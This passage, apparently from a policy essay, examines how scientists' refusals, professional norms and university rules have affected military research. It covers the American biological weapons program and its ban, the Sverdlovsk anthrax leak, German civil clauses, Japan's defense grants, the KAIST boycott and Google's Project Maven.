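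By 1967 some of the society's members wanted to dissolve the committee. At a meeting in California that November, its defenders' best argument was that it gave the society a chance to influence weapons policy. But in a ballot the following January, the Northern California Branch of the American Society for Microbiology printed a statement from critics who said the committee had very little influence. The committee learned about the research piecemeal, and the Army did not have to follow its advice. Other civilian advisers met more often and saw everything. The critics, who included the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, believed that dissolving the committee "would in no way affect the biological warfare effort". They wanted a new committee that would publish its conclusions and oppose secret research.

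R. L. Dimmick, who claimed to be "principally a pacifist", argued against dissolving the committee. Dimmick expected the Defense Department to treat the dissolution as a hostile act, and thought that a new committee would be only a "propaganda platform" without the department's cooperation. Critics of secret work face this problem because they depend on the people they criticize for information.

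The committee had already voted unanimously to recommend its own dissolution. Its chairman, James Moulder, thought that the society should not have a standing committee for any government agency. Other committee members supported Detrick but complained that an Army reorganization had left them advising nobody important. When the society's leaders accepted the recommendation in May 1968, Luria, by then its president, announced the decision as an ethical stand against secret military research. Many of the society's members were furious, and a meeting the next day voted 172 to 58 to bring the committee back. Luria then polled the society's wider council by mail, carefully avoiding talk of ethics, and the council backed the dissolution.

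The society therefore refused only to keep lending its name to an advisory committee. Most of those who voted in May plainly did not want to condemn the weapons. The committee had provided little scrutiny, so the society's decision did little to reduce it.

Individual scientists went further. In 1968, 16 of the 20 speakers invited to a symposium for Detrick's 25th anniversary withdrew after colleagues protested. Detrick replaced some of them and held the symposium anyway. At the society's 1969 meeting, protesters organized a talk against germ warfare by the Harvard molecular biologist Matthew Meselson. They estimated that more than 400 people came.

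The stigma seems to have grown mostly after the government gave up the weapons. Many of the society's presidents in the 1950s and 1960s had ties to germ warfare research, but Vogel finds only three after 1970 who had ever had any connection to Detrick. Microbiologists also stopped talking about the subject. Their society did not officially address biological warfare again until the 1990s, so for decades it provided little organized expertise on a danger its members understood unusually well.

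### Why Nixon ended the program

Meselson also worked from inside government, as a consultant to the US arms control agency. In 1963 he visited Detrick and heard that germ weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. The Army saw this as an advantage, but Meselson thought it was a reason to stop. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill just as many people.

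Meselson also encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). After Richard Nixon became president in 1969, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who knew Meselson from Harvard, ran into him at an airport and asked for advice. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, their friendship played a significant role in what followed.

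On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things make. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile, though it continued defensive research. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to use biological weapons, so the decision was harder than it sounds in the foundation's account, which says Nixon's National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary.

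The military case for the weapons was still poor. Germs take days to make soldiers sick, the wind may carry them the wrong way, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The weapons did work, however, and according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the program just when 25 years of effort had finally succeeded.

Politics also contributed to the ban. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and journalists and members of Congress began asking about chemical and biological weapons together. Vogel reports that the administration's internal reviewers considered germ weapons research politically embarrassing and of little military benefit.

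Military judgment probably mattered most, since thousands of scientists also opposed nuclear weapons and no president gave those up. Advice probably came next, because Meselson could give a president's adviser a non-moral reason to stop. Refusal had the least direct effect. There is no sign that Detrick stopped a project for lack of scientists, although the withdrawals and protests added to the embarrassment.

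Meselson's success counts against the argument that refusal backfires, which is based on the assumption that people lose their influence if they won't do the work. Meselson never built germ weapons and publicly opposed them, yet had more effect on the program than the society's advisory committee did in 13 years. A personal connection to Kissinger helped, though, and very few scientists have a connection like that.

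Detrick's own scientists had a hard time afterward. The laboratory lost hundreds of its nearly 1,500 employees while officials argued about its future. The microbiologists' society lobbied to save it, and much of it became a cancer research center in 1972. Conversion worked better there than at MIT's missile guidance laboratory because the government had stopped funding the weapons and eventually funded cancer research instead.

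### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective use. They also give up any equipment for using germs or toxins as weapons.

Whether a laboratory violates the treaty depends on how much of a germ it grows and why, not on which germ it is. It may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs. The treaty has no inspectors to check this. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had long resisted inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. Diplomats later spent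 years drafting an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors, but it broke the treaty with a program in which tens of thousands of people eventually worked. The country had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Soon after signing the treaty, it created Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and drugs but also secretly developed weapons, alongside the military's own laboratories. Western governments learned how large the program was only after the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain in 1989.

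### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from sick animals. The explanation was believable because anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution. Officials eventually reported 96 cases and 64 deaths.

According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the Soviet military did not tell even local health authorities what the outbreak was, though they might have saved more lives if they had known. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on April 11, after at least 14 people had died. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and workers burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, but the people at risk were those who had been in a particular part of the city on a particular day. Victims most often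 fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, so a prompt warning would have left time to treat many of them.

American intelligence agencies suspected the truth fairly early. According to the National Security Archive, reports of the outbreak led them to reexamine satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited.

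Outside scientists were slower. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the official account, and Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains how they worked out what had happened.

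The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. But the team obtained a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list. Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them.

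The team then mapped where 66 victims had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

Five of the victims were military reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at an army base inside it, beginning on Monday, April 2. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of April. From this evidence, Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 on April 2. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

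A Russian official had objected that a leak from the compound would have killed far more people nearby than downwind. The team answered that a cloud widens as it travels, so it reaches more people, though each receives a smaller dose. In their model, the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometers from the source, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4.

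Their estimates of how much anthrax escaped ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. They could not tell what the compound had been doing or why it leaked. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also believed hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown toward the city, which seems much too high. About 2% of the workers fell ill in a factory building less than three kilometers downwind, and even 2% of the entire city would have been 24,000 people.

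The accident supports the premise that less examined work is less safe, though a filter could be missing at any facility. The clearest harm from secrecy came after the leak, when it delayed treatment. As with the Patriot missile, researchers working in the open needed access before they could settle the question. American analysts with secret information had been closer to the truth for years, but they couldn't prove it to people who distrusted the US government.

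### Whether refusal drove the Soviet program into hiding

The Soviet program is a poor example of displacement, because Western scientists' refusal probably had very little to do with Soviet secrecy. The program was decades older than the American protests, and nobody moved work from Fort Detrick to Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government hid most of its military research, including research on weapons that no treaty banned.

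The treaty gave Soviet leaders a new reason to hide their program, because admitting to it would have meant confessing to a violation. Nixon's decision may also have encouraged them to expand it, either to gain an advantage or because they assumed the Americans were lying. But these would be effects of government decisions, and they could have happened even if every microbiologist in the United States had supported Fort Detrick.

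The Soviet case also shows a limit to stigma. American protesters could embarrass Fort Detrick because newspapers covered the protests and colleagues could publicly refuse its invitations. Soviet biologists couldn't put this kind of public pressure on their country's program. Some also had a strong professional reason to join it, since weapons money paid for modern molecular biology that the Soviet Union otherwise funded poorly.

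The ban may still have done a lot of good. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) credits the convention with limits that have "kept us safe from biological warfare". That effect is hard to show, because states rarely used germ weapons before 1972 either, apart from Japan's attacks on China around the Second World War. But the convention gave other governments a standard to hold Russia to, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

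### Accidents in defensive laboratories

The convention allows defensive research, which has also had serious accidents. After 1969 the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick took over the American work on vaccines and treatments. *Structuring Biodefense* (Okutani, 2007) argues that this unclassified program improved medical defenses without a secret offensive program beside it. It also argues that the secrecy the government imposed on some of the work after the terrorist attacks of 2001 would make the country less safe.

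In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live spores in an anthrax sample from the Army. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which was supposed to kill the spores with radiation before shipping them to laboratories that develop detectors and other defenses. The Pentagon discovered that Dugway had been sending out live spores for about a decade. The shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories, some of them by way of other laboratories, in every state and several foreign countries. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

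A Pentagon review that July found that Dugway's methods for killing the spores and checking that they were dead were unreliable, and that the military's laboratories did not share a standard procedure. A later Army investigation blamed complacency among Dugway's leaders. In 2016 Congress's auditors found 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which American laboratories had failed to fully inactivate dangerous germs. They said the true number was unknown because there was no consistent way of reporting such cases.

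The laboratories at Dugway were legal and had official overseers, yet the failure went on for years. An outside user then caught it with a simple test, and the government published what had gone wrong. At Sverdlovsk, the cause came out more than a decade later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Openness didn't prevent the mistake at Dugway, but made it much easier to find and fix.

### What carries over to AI

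Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite biology as a model. In a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, AI researchers compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. They added that these scientists had broadly supported the treaties against such weapons. This was a fair description of biologists in 2015, but in 1968 microbiologists were deeply divided, and much of their leadership had ties to Detrick. The division among AI researchers today is therefore not so different from the one among microbiologists then.

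The comparison with biological weapons is much weaker on military usefulness. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. The United States could give up germ weapons with little military loss because it had nuclear ones. No existing weapon makes military AI unnecessary in the same way, and armies already use AI for tasks from maintenance to targeting. Scharre and Lamberth therefore see more hope for limits on particular uses than for a ban on all military AI.

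The Soviet program shows what can happen when nobody can verify that a country is keeping to a treaty, which is the problem Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work on. A military AI system may be even harder to inspect than a germ laboratory. Anthrax leaves bodies and a trail of spores downwind, but an army can copy a model or change its software without leaving any sign visible to outsiders.

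Commercial demand makes restraint harder still because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, civilian AI is so close to military AI. Biology has a version of this problem, since the same tanks can grow germs for vaccines or weapons. But an anthrax bomb has no civilian use, whereas a program that finds vehicles in drone footage has many civilian customers.

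## University bans in Germany, Japan and South Korea

A university rule against military research can cover every kind of weapon but applies at only one institution, whereas the biological weapons treaty bans one kind of weapon in every country that joins it. Dozens of German universities have such rules, and Japan's main scientific body has opposed military research since 1950. In 2018, foreign researchers boycotted a South Korean university over its work with an arms maker. The German rules and the Korean boycott came after MIT and Stanford decided to part with their weapons laboratories, while Japan's first statement came earlier.

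### What German civil clauses forbid

A civil clause binds a university to civilian or peaceful research. By campaigners' usual count, about 70 of Germany's more than 400 universities and colleges have one. They are spread unevenly across the country. In July 2026, four universities in the state of Hesse had a clause, according to ntv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026). Among Berlin's state universities, only the Technical University (TU Berlin) has one. Thuringia's higher education law requires all of the state's universities to adopt one but lets them choose the wording.

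TU Berlin's clause dates from May 1991. Allied rules had prevented weapons research there until German reunification, and the academic senate decided to continue the ban because of the university's part in arms research before and during the Second World War. *Kooperationen von Hochschulen des Landes Berlin mit militärischen und sicherheitstechnischen Institutionen* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026), a set of government answers to a state legislator, reproduces the full text. The university takes no contracts or grants for research relevant to armaments. If there is doubt, the applicant has to show that the goal is not primarily military, and if the doubt remains, the university won't manage the money or employ anyone on the project. The senate also admitted in 1991 that it could not stop others from misusing published results for military purposes.

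TU Berlin counts a project as armaments research if it mainly serves to develop weapons or is meant for use by armed forces. Because this definition depends on the project's purpose, it excludes a great deal of research that armies could use. The university allows basic research that an army might one day use, as long as neither the researchers nor the funder intends that use. For example, a new method for recognizing objects in images would almost always be allowed.

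### How often the clauses stop a project

TU Berlin enforces its civil clause by requiring anyone who applies for outside funding to declare on a form whether the project is mainly civilian or military. The university looks more closely at a project if something suggests a military aim, and the president makes the final decision. According to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Zivilklausel und Freiheit von Forschung und Lehre* (2026), the university examines two or three cases a year. In almost all of them, the researchers cleared up the doubts or the university and its partners wrote a civilian goal into the contract. The leadership approved the large majority of the cases that reached it, and no researcher has gone to court over the clause.

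At that rate, there would be 20 to 30 examinations in a decade and probably only a few refusals. The exact number of refusals isn't public because the university doesn't report them to the state government. The clause also doesn't apply to research that professors fund from their ordinary university budget or do as a paid sideline, so a professor can advise an arms company on the side without any check.

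Thuringia's universities have stopped even less research. State law requires them to check doubtful projects and publish the results with reasons. Thüringer Landtag's *Umsetzung der Zivilklausel an den Hochschulen in Thüringen* (2025), in which the state government answers a legislator's questions, lists how many cases the review bodies at eleven institutions have handled since 2014. The University of Erfurt's ethics board handled 205, but the review bodies deal with many subjects, including the protection of minors. The other ten institutions handled four cases between them in about eleven years, including one at the University of Jena and two at the music college in Weimar.

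The government knew of no defense or security research at any state university in Thuringia since 2019, so the review bodies had nothing to refuse. The clauses may have deterred researchers from proposing military projects. It may also be that few researchers wanted to do such projects, or that they describe their work in civilian terms.

The Technical University of Ilmenau shows how much a ban's effect can depend on how a project is described. Its ethics committee meets about once a month and has not handled a single case. From 2021 to 2024, Ilmenau received about €868,000 for a project called MuQuaNet from a university that belongs to the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. The state government says the project concerned general computer security and was not defense research. That may well be correct, since armies and hospitals both need secure networks. But a clause that restricts research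 only by its purpose can still allow a lot of military funding.

These counts show that universities very rarely use civil clauses to turn down a project. They can't show that the clauses have no effect, because they leave out researchers and companies that never proposed one. TU Berlin's contracts are the best evidence that the clauses restrict research, since a funder who agrees to a civilian goal has accepted a narrower project. Nobody outside the university can tell whether those agreements changed the research itself or only the wording of the contracts.

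### Bavaria's ban on the bans

A Bavarian law that took effect in August 2024 forbids civil clauses and any other restriction of research to civilian uses. It allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies. Under the law, universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and must do so if the state's science ministry decides, at the Bundeswehr's request, that national security requires it.

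A trade union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law. On March 3, 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the cooperation requirement because only the federal government can legislate on defense. The ban on civil clauses survived because the judges dismissed that part of the challenge as inadmissible, according to the court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026). The plaintiffs had not shown how the ban violated a basic right. Only a holder of universities' right to govern themselves could complain that the ban interfered with it, and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs.

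The court added that the ban helps individual researchers, because it prevents a university from stopping inventors who want their results to have military uses. A Berlin legislator from the far-right AfD party then said the court had decided that Bavaria may prohibit civil clauses, but the judges had not gone that far. Berlin's government replied that whether a clause is compatible with academic freedom depends on its wording, and that it had no plans for a similar ban.

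Supporters of the Bavarian law understand academic freedom as each researcher's freedom to choose a topic and a partner, while the plaintiffs understood it as a university's freedom to decide its principles collectively. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the state government called its rule a "ban on a ban" and said that universities could still make nonmilitary research their focus. Under the supporters' definition, a clause like TU Berlin's, which mostly governs what the administration will accept, is easier to defend than one that restricts what professors may study.

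Doubts about legality have already weakened clauses outside Bavaria. The University of Paderborn's senate rewrote its clause on July 8, 2026. In *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026), the university's student parliament complains that the main reason given was that civil clauses are unconstitutional, and that this opinion came from the university's employment lawyer, not a constitutional expert. The student parliament opposed the change, so its account is partisan. Paderborn's state, North Rhine-Westphalia, had removed a similar clause from its higher education law in 2019.

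### Kassel's vote of November 4, 2026

The University of Kassel, in a part of Hesse with a large arms industry, had one of the stricter clauses. It began as a student initiative and entered the university's basic rules in 2013. Changing those rules takes two senate votes. The first passed in June 2026, and the senate moved the second from early July to November 4 after protests. Zivile Uni Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the website of a staff group that wanted to keep the clause, gives the old wording and the wording passed in June.

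| | Old clause | Wording passed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Research and teaching are "exclusively" committed to peaceful goals | The university is committed to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy |
| Civilian use | Research, especially on technical systems, is directed toward civilian use | Researchers are aware that civilian and potential military uses are hard to separate |
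| Enforcement | A project that breaks the clause gets no extra university money | The university supports researchers through an "orderly procedure" |

The senate approved the change on November 4. Students occupied a lecture hall until they were cleared out (Dünkler, 2026, *Studentenprotest an der Uni Kassel*). In an earlier student ballot, 82% had voted to keep the old clause. The education union GEW Hessen counted 876 signatures on the staff group's petition and about 400 people at a demonstration during the meeting. Opponents complained that 319 professors have nine of the senate's 17 seats while more than 21,000 students have three. Germany's constitutional court has required since 1973 that professors have the decisive say on research, so this imbalance isn't unique to Kassel.

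The senate's speaker, Stephan Theobald, gave his personal reasons in Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel*. Theobald, a hydraulic engineer who has never done arms research and does not plan to, thought that people had misread the old clause as a ban. The constitution protects each researcher's choice of topic, so a university's basic rules can only urge researchers to avoid a topic, not forbid it. His other reason was that many technologies have both civilian and military uses. A drone with a thermal camera can find people lost in a forest, but it can also find soldiers to attack.

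Stefan Stache, a union representative in the university senate, replied in Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026) that civilian goods have always had military uses, and that research should be judged by its purpose. That test works well for a contract to help a drone follow soldiers, but it is hard to apply to a general method of recognizing warm objects. Much of the AI research that armies use consists of general methods like this, so even Kassel's old clause would not have restricted most of it.

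If Theobald is right that people took the clause for a ban, it may have had more effect than its legal force suggests. An arms company that believes a university forbids military research is unlikely to propose any, and a review committee would have no record of projects that were never proposed. This effect would also explain why people fought so hard over a rule with such a weak penalty. If Kassel publishes how many military projects it accepts over the next few years, the figures should provide a useful test.

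Only the "orderly procedure" replaces the old clause as a check, and the wording doesn't say who will run it, what it will examine or whether it can stop a project. The staff group had asked for a much stronger check, an elected ethics committee with its own budget, the power to make binding decisions and a duty to account for them within the university. Since 2014, Germany's main research funder and its national academy have also encouraged universities to have committees for research that could be misused to cause serious harm, and many now have one. These committees mostly give advice on ethics and aren't meant to test whether a military system works.

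A well-designed review procedure might improve safety more than the old civil clause did. A committee could ask who will test a system and whether the researchers may publish its failures, while a civil clause only determines whether a project is allowed on campus. But a promise to support researchers does not establish such a committee.

### Bremen reconsiders the first civil clause

The University of Bremen adopted Germany's first civil clause in 1986. The clause was voluntary, and arguments about cooperation with arms companies continued, so in 2015 the state wrote the rule into its higher education law. On December 3, 2026, the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP announced that they wanted to abolish it and would go to court. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) reports that Henrike Müller, a Green politician who proposed the 2015 law and is now the senator for science, also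 wants to abolish it.

Müller's change of mind is probably a better sign of where German opinion is heading than the lawsuit is. Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded many Germans who had opposed military research that their country needs stronger armed forces. A rule that depends on disapproval of weapons will tend to lose support when a nearby war makes weapons look necessary, which is also when armies are in the greatest hurry to use new ones.

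### Where German military research goes

Military research in Germany has always taken place mainly outside civilian universities. The Bundeswehr has its own universities in Hamburg and Munich. Several institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, an applied research organization, also work on defense. One of them, FKIE near Bonn, studies command systems and unmanned vehicles, and grew out of an organization that had done research for the defense ministry for decades. Companies such as the drone maker Helsing now do much of the work on military AI.

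Thuringia's figures show what this division looks like in one state. While its universities reported no defense research, Fraunhofer reported four Bundeswehr contracts since 2019:

| Work | Value |
|---|---|
| Combining fiber laser beams to reach higher power | €2,463,836 |
| Preparing further work on scaling up lasers, for the Bundeswehr's test center for weapons and ammunition | €654,205 |
| Improving optical and electronic reconnaissance | €210,001 |
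| A mobile 3D scanner for training at the military police school | €40,000 |

The total is about €3.4 million, and Fraunhofer has other contracts that are secret. The law that makes universities review doubtful projects does not cover research institutes, so none of this work needed an ethics review.

There is no sign that a university had refused any of these contracts, although the military research is going on in a place with fewer checks and more secrecy, as expected under the backfire argument. Fraunhofer exists to do contract research and would probably have won the laser work even if every university in Thuringia had wanted it. The institute does escape ethics review, but that review would not have tested the lasers.

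In Germany, civil clauses seem to have preserved a division of labor more than they have moved or reduced military research. They may have kept some companies away from campus and narrowed a few contracts. They also changed how some researchers describe their projects. Nobody appears to have studied whether any German military system is more or less safe as a result.

### Japan's Science Council and the defense grants

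The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists and advises the government, declared in 1950 that scientists would never take part in research for war. It made a similar statement in 1967, after people learned that the US Army had been paying for Japanese research and had helped fund a physics conference in Kyoto. Neither statement was legally binding. They were easy to follow for decades because the Japanese military offered universities very little money.

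That changed in 2015, when the defense ministry began funding outside research on basic technologies with possible defense uses. The program's budget grew from 300 million yen in its first year to 600 million in its second and 11 billion, or roughly $100 million, in 2017. The ministry said researchers could publish their results and would not receive secret information.

In March 2017 the Science Council responded with a third statement. It reaffirmed the first two and found many problems in the program, above all that officials of the ministry's procurement agency would oversee the projects and could interfere in them. It asked each university to set up a review of research that might serve the military and to be careful about where funding came from, but it did not tell scientists to refuse the money. Some universities went further. Kyoto University announced in 2018 that it would not do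 military research, and Hokkaido University gave up the rest of a grant it had won in 2016 to study reducing drag on ships' hulls.

The procurement agency publishes the number of applications each year, so this program is the best available measure of whether a professional norm can keep researchers from working for a military.

| Year | All applications | From universities | Universities' share |
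|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 109 | 58 | 53% |
| 2016 | 44 | 23 | 52% |
| 2017 | 104 | 22 | 21% |
| 2018 | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| 2019 (first call) | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 2020 | 120 | 9 | 8% |
| 2021 | 91 | 12 | 13% |
| 2022 | 102 | 11 | 11% |
| 2023 | 119 | 23 | 19% |
| 2024 | 203 | 44 | 22% |
| 2025 | 340 | 123 | 36% |

University applications fell from 58 to 23 before the 2017 statement, the largest early drop. Applications from companies and research institutes fell just as quickly that year, so the universities' share hardly changed. The most likely reason for the drop is that only nine of the 109 applicants in 2015 won funding, though many academics were already campaigning against the program.

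The figures for 2017 are much better evidence that a norm influenced universities. The budget grew about eighteenfold, and applications from companies and institutes rose from 21 to 82. Universities, though short of money, submitted 22 applications, one fewer than the year before. Over the next five years they averaged about ten a year. At the 2016 rate, they would have submitted 138 applications from 2017 to 2022 instead of 74.

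The norm may not explain the whole difference. No university won a grant as the lead institution in 2017, which would have discouraged even applicants with no moral objection. The count also leaves out universities that joined a project led by a company or an institute. Still, it is hard to explain why academics would ignore such a large increase in funding unless many of them, or their universities, thought they shouldn't take it.

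The effect did not last. University applications doubled in 2023, nearly doubled again in 2024 and almost tripled in 2025 to 123, more than twice the number in the program's first year. The Science Council had not withdrawn its statement, but in 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, its president, Takaaki Kajita, wrote to a government minister that research could no longer be divided simply into work with military uses and work without them. Years of tight university budgets had also made the grants more attractive. Japan has about 800 universities, so 123 applications do not mean that most academics have changed their minds. But once about a hundred research groups are willing to ignore the norm, it can't keep much labor out of military research.

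Politicians in the governing party criticized the Science Council of Japan over its 2017 statement opposing military research, and in 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of its nominees without explaining why. A 2025 law provided for turning the council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The government had other complaints about the council, so not all of this should be treated as punishment for opposing military research.

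For about six years, Japan's norm reduced the amount of military research that universities offered to do. The ministry still had enough projects because companies and public institutes such as Japan's space agency applied instead, so the norm mostly changed who did the program's research. Some university groups had skills that no company could match, and their projects may never have happened, but the application figures can't show how many.

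The shift of research from universities to companies may have reduced open review, because companies could publish under the same terms but had less reason to. The case provides very little evidence about the safety of military AI, though. The Japanese program funded early research on subjects such as materials, sensors and propulsion, long before anyone built a weapon, and there is no known fault in a Japanese system that the absent academics would have caught.

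### The boycott of KAIST

In South Korea, by contrast, the refusal came from abroad. In February 2018 KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, opened a center for military AI with Hanwha Systems, part of one of South Korea's largest arms makers. A Korean newspaper reported that the center would help develop autonomous weapons. Foreign researchers had reasons to take the report seriously. Another Hanwha company made cluster munitions, which more than 100 countries have banned, and in 2015 Hanwha had bought the Samsung company that developed an armed sentry robot for the border with North Korea.

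On April 4, 2018, more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries announced in a letter that they would boycott KAIST. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, organized the letter. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join any research project with it until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They didn't ask KAIST to close the center or end its partnership with Hanwha.

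KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would do no research that violated human dignity, including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signers called off the boycott on April 9, the day governments met in Geneva to discuss such weapons. Walsh counted the promise not to develop these weapons and the commitment to human control as significant concessions.

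The boycott succeeded by its signers' own standard in less than a week, because the university could easily meet the demand and had much to lose by refusing. Unlike an army, a university that wants to be among the best in the world depends on foreign colleagues for joint papers, visits and recruitment. Japan's Science Council and Kassel's students had nothing comparable to withhold.

It is much harder to show that the boycott changed any research. The center had announced four projects when it opened: command and decision systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, training systems for aircraft, and technology for recognizing and tracking objects. Shin's assurance did not rule out any of them. Software that recognizes and tracks objects is a large part of what an autonomous weapon needs, and a company can connect it to a gun without help from the university that developed it.

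The assurance was also difficult to check. Governments had not agreed on what "meaningful human control" requires, and the signers got no right to inspect the center or see its contracts. Shin maintained that KAIST had not planned to build autonomous weapons and that the promise described what it already intended. If so, the boycott changed only what the university said in public, though it may have stopped KAIST from building such weapons if the university had planned to.

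### What KAIST and Hanwha did afterward

KAIST kept working with Hanwha. In 2021 they opened a joint center for space research, for which Hanwha promised 10 billion won, about $9 million at the time. There is much less public information about what the military AI center produced after 2018, so outsiders cannot easily confirm that it kept to the assurance, though there is no public evidence of a breach.

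Hanwha went on developing armed robots. One is Arion-SMET, a six-wheeled vehicle that can carry supplies, follow soldiers and mount a remotely operated gun. American forces tested it in Hawaii in 2023. The vehicle can also detect gunfire and turn the gun toward the source, but a person decides whether to shoot. That keeps it within the wording of Shin's promise, which in any case bound only KAIST.

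Something similar happened with the cluster munitions mentioned in the argument over KAIST. After some foreign investors had refused to hold Hanwha's shares, the company spun off its cluster munitions business in 2020. This improved Hanwha's record, but the new company continued to make the weapons.

The boycott won a public commitment and may have made other universities more careful about announcing such partnerships. There is no evidence that it reduced military AI research in South Korea or moved any of it elsewhere. Its effect on safety is also unknown, partly because of what the signers demanded. They had enough leverage to get an answer within days, and they could have asked KAIST to publish the center's projects and test results or to let independent experts visit. They instead sought a promise about one kind of weapon, which was easier to get but gave nobody a way to find out whether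 the center's systems worked.

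## Google's exit from Project Maven and its return to military work

In April 2018, while foreign researchers were boycotting KAIST, thousands of Google employees asked the company to give up a military contract. Google agreed two months later and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, and in 2026 it sold the Pentagon access to its leading models for classified work. Google's record shows how long one company's pledge lasted, and it is a good test of displacement because other companies openly took over the work Google refused.

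### What Project Maven did

The Pentagon started Maven because it had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the project's founding memo, assigned a small team to field software that would find and classify objects in video from the campaign against Islamic State, and to add improvements in 90-day rounds. A steering group of Pentagon officials, officers and lawyers would supervise the team. The director of operational testing received a copy of the memo but was not named in it as a supervisor.

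At first the software looked for 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense. Gregory Allen (2017), who criticized Google's withdrawal the next year, described the early work in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. People labeled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software. Analysts tried unfinished versions and told the developers what went wrong. By December 2017, about six months after the project received funding, the first algorithms were supporting real drone missions. Allen reported strong praise from the analysts but no error rates.

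Experts from companies and universities had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow task in which lives weren't at stake and an occasional failure wouldn't be disastrous. Counting cars fit that description. But Allen pointed out that the same video can help an officer decide whether a person is a lawful target, and the founding memo already included plans to extend the technology to other intelligence work. Employees who worried about where the project would lead had good reason for concern.

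### The petition and Google's AI principles

Google won its part of Maven in September 2017 and tried to hide it by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Executives later told employees the contract was worth only $9 million, but had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Journalists revealed Google's role in March 2018. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and give up "warfare technology" for good. In May, hundreds of academics backed the employees in a letter that also asked Google to support a ban on autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*).

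On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She said Google would not have pursued Maven if it had known about the backlash, according to City AM's *Google backtracks over controversial military drone project Maven*. In public, Google described the work as low-resolution object identification meant to save lives, and it never said Maven was unsafe.

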